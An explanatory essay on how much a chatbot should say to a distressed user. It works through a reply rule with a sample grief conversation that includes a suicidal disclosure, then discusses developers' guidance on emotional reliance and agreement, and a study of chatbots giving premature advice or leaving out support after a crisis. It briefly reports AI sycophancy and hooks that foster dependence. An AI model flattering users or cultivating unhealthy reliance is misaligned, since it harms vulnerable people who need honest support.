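1. If the user may be in danger, ask about it directly, give emergency contacts and alert a human reviewer. Ignore the word limits.
2. If the user has returned to the same question with nothing new, ask one question that invites another view.
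3. If the user asks for an opinion, or states someone else's motives as fact, answer in up to 60 words and disagree where the evidence is missing.
4. If the user has finished and hasn't said what they want, ask whether they want thoughts or would rather work it out first. Ask this only once.
5. Otherwise, reflect what the user wrote in up to 20 words and make no offer.

Suppose the conversation starts with the message about the funeral. The user mentions a remark about the eulogy but doesn't say what it was, so the story is probably unfinished and the fifth instruction applies. The system replies, "Four months on, you still can't tell whether you did something wrong."

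The user goes on: "I told my cousin it made Dad sound like a saint. He laughed, and then she got up and". The message breaks off, so the system stays brief again: "Your cousin laughed, and she got up." If the user had sent the message by accident while still typing, it would be better to wait.

In the third message, the user finishes the story: "She left. She'd written it herself. That's all that happened, and I just keep asking myself why she won't pick up." Now the system asks, "Do you want my thoughts on this, or would you rather work it out here first?"

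The user wants the system's thoughts, and adds, "I think she's punishing me. She's always been cruel." The system has to disagree here: "It makes sense that four months of silence hurts. But I don't know that she's punishing you, and you may not either. She had written that eulogy and may have heard the laugh. She could be hurt, or embarrassed about walking out." This reply is the longest so far, at 42 words. It avoids making the other person "feel like a villain", which one of Liu and Ishfaq's participants didn't want an AI to do.

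In the fifth message, the user asks again why she won't pick up. More theories would prolong the brooding, so the system answers, "I can't work that out from here. Is there a way to see these four months that would be easier to live with, even if you never find out why?"

The user replies, "No. Honestly, I don't want to wake up tomorrow." The system shouldn't assume the user is just exhausted. Danger overrides everything else in the rule, so the system would reply, "I'm taking that seriously. Are you thinking of killing yourself? Do you have anything near you that you could use? If you might act on this, call your local emergency number now. Who could be with you tonight?" The app would also show a crisis line for the user's country and alert a reviewer. Clinicians, not the model, should write this reply and test it.

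The six replies total 145 words, while six replies of the usual length would total 636. How the words are distributed matters more than the total, and the rule could fail at several points. An echo such as "Your cousin laughed, and she got up" may sound as mechanical as ELIZA. The fourth reply works only if the system recognises that the user is stating a guess about motives as fact. The fifth asks a hopeful question of someone who turns out to be close to despair, and may have made things worse by inviting the answer "no". A better system might have checked on the user's state first.

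The rule also doesn't cover the next day. If the user returns and writes about work, a twelve-word reflection on their workload would ignore what happened the night before. After a crisis, the system needs to remember to ask how the user is, even if that makes its first reply longer.

### What developers tell their models

Published instructions from OpenAI and Anthropic address dependence and agreement more directly than response length. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train Claude, judges reliance by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend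 is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion.

Anthropic's constitution also warns against holding back too much. It states that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" and treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. This is consistent with answering a user who asks for advice, but Claude must still judge whether a tenth theory about the sister is something the user would endorse on reflection.

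The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more specific. In conversations about mental health, the model was to begin by acknowledging the user's feelings, help the user feel heard instead of trying to fix the problem, and avoid pretending to know what the user was going through. If a user asked "Should I break up with him?", the model was to leave the decision to the user and ask when things had started to change. This approach is largely non-directive, but it doesn't favour brevity. The recommended reply to the lonely user contains two offers and a question in 33 words.

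The model was told that in these conversations it "should never change or quit the conversation", which conflicts with the evidence on rumination. The instruction protects people in crisis from a chatbot that backs away, and OpenAI's example of a bad reply to a suicidal user changes the subject because the topic is uncomfortable. But if applied to every conversation about mental health, the instruction would also stop a chatbot from asking a brooding user about tomorrow or suggesting they stop for the night.

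The model reply to a suicidal user also falls short of what Steenstra's experts recommended. It offers sympathy, suggests contacting someone the user trusts and gives two crisis numbers, but it doesn't ask whether the user intends to act or has the means.

OpenAI gave each instruction a level of authority. Users could override the default guidance on mental health, for instance by telling ChatGPT to skip the sympathy and keep its replies short. Nobody could override the rule against relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human ones. Under the same heading, OpenAI told the model not to escalate emotional closeness, for example by telling a lonely user that it feels happy when they talk. Leaving out such statements is also the cut that Kirk's trial supports best.

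OpenAI has also tried to measure "emotional reliance", which it defines, according to Search Engine Journal, as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, that led to 65% to 80% fewer replies falling short of the company's standards. That figure covers several kinds of sensitive conversation, and it measures how well ChatGPT followed OpenAI's standards, not whether users became less reliant. In a later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which would rule out at least some hooks.

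In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The update added a default on supporting human agency and guidance on using memories to understand what people want, and it removed much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how much to say to someone in distress is usually a difficult case, and with fewer style instructions, the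 decision probably depends more on the model's own judgement.

The rules can also depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. It also requires a protocol for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. Break reminders interrupt a long session but don't change the replies, and a teenager could go over the same quarrel for almost three hours before seeing one.

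### Testing what a chatbot leaves out

Qi's graders scored replies one at a time, but judging timing requires following the whole conversation, because the same advice can be too early at first and overdue a few days later.

Min and colleagues built such a test with three mental health professionals. They used chat histories donated by 22 people to create simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions with an AI that could remember earlier ones. Halfway through, each simulated user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In some versions, the user never mentioned the crisis again, and in others they mentioned it one to three more times.

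After the crisis, a language model tracked whether the user was in immediate danger, settling, open to next steps or rebuilding a routine. It moved the user forward one stage only after two separate messages showed that they were ready, and any new crisis returned them to the first stage. The researchers then checked whether the AI's advice suited the user's stage. For example, they considered it premature to urge someone in the middle of a panic attack to take up long-term therapy, unless the user had asked about it, and late to offer only breathing exercises to someone who wanted a plan.

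21% of the AI's advice was premature when users didn't return to the crisis, compared with 15% when they did. To check whether this was the AI's usual behavior, the researchers compared the period after a crisis with calm stretches of the same conversations, excluding moments of immediate danger. Premature advice was about three times as common after a crisis (7.4% compared with 2.3%).

They also counted sessions in which the AI left out support the clinicians expected. The table shows late advice as a share of the advice given once the user was ready for next steps, and missing support as a share of sessions.

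| Crisis | Late advice, user doesn't return to it | Late advice, user returns to it | Missing support, user doesn't return to it | Missing support, user returns to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 26% | 21% | 59% | 31% |
| Self-harm | 19% | 17% | 61% | 38% |
| Anxiety | 42% | 26% | 83% | 67% |

The AI did something the clinicians considered unproductive in only about 2% of sessions. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that counted only harmful replies, even though it often failed to follow up or help plan what to do next. The drops in late advice when users returned to the crisis could be due to chance, but the overall drop in missing support was statistically significant.

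A chatbot can't do well on this test by saying little. If it gave no advice, it would avoid premature advice, but its sessions would be missing a lot of support. It also can't do well by giving every kind of advice at once, because some of it would come too early.

The results come from one AI, Google's open model Gemma 4-31B, and language models did the scoring. The study did not measure effects on real users. The figures for missing support also depend on what clinicians expect, and someone who never mentions a crisis again may not want reminders of it. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using their findings to argue for more intervention by default.

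Most people who confide in a chatbot aren't in a crisis, so designers would also need a test for ordinary distress. Counsellors could go through real conversations, with the users' consent, and mark moments when a listener should hold back and moments when the user needs something more. They should do this without seeing what the user wrote next, which may have biased Qi's graders. A fair score would give both kinds of moment equal weight:

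score = ½ × (share of quiet moments where the AI held back + share of other moments where it gave what was needed)

A program that always printed "I see" would get 50%, and so would one that always gave full and correct advice. Leaving something out earns credit only when it is done at the right time.

### Training on what happens later

Developers could use such a score in training, in place of a rater's preference between two replies. Training aimed at one kind of conversation seems to work. When Anthropic added data on relationship guidance to the training of Claude Opus 4.7, the model's rate of sycophancy in that area was half that of the previous model, and sycophancy also fell in other areas. However, good timing is much harder to label than agreement.

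Even a perfect score for timing would only show that the AI matched the counsellors' judgement. To find out whether the counsellors were right, developers would have to ask users about their problems weeks later, as in the proposed trial of reply length. Training a model directly on those answers would be hard. One user might receive three hundred replies in a month, and a single rating at the end can't show which replies helped, or whether the user would have recovered anyway.

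It would be more practical to run such a trial on three or four complete rules like the one in the funeral example, and then train the model to follow whichever left people better off. The surveys would have to include people who had stopped using the chatbot, because the company's usage figures wouldn't show whether a user left because the sister had finally called or because the chatbot was no help.
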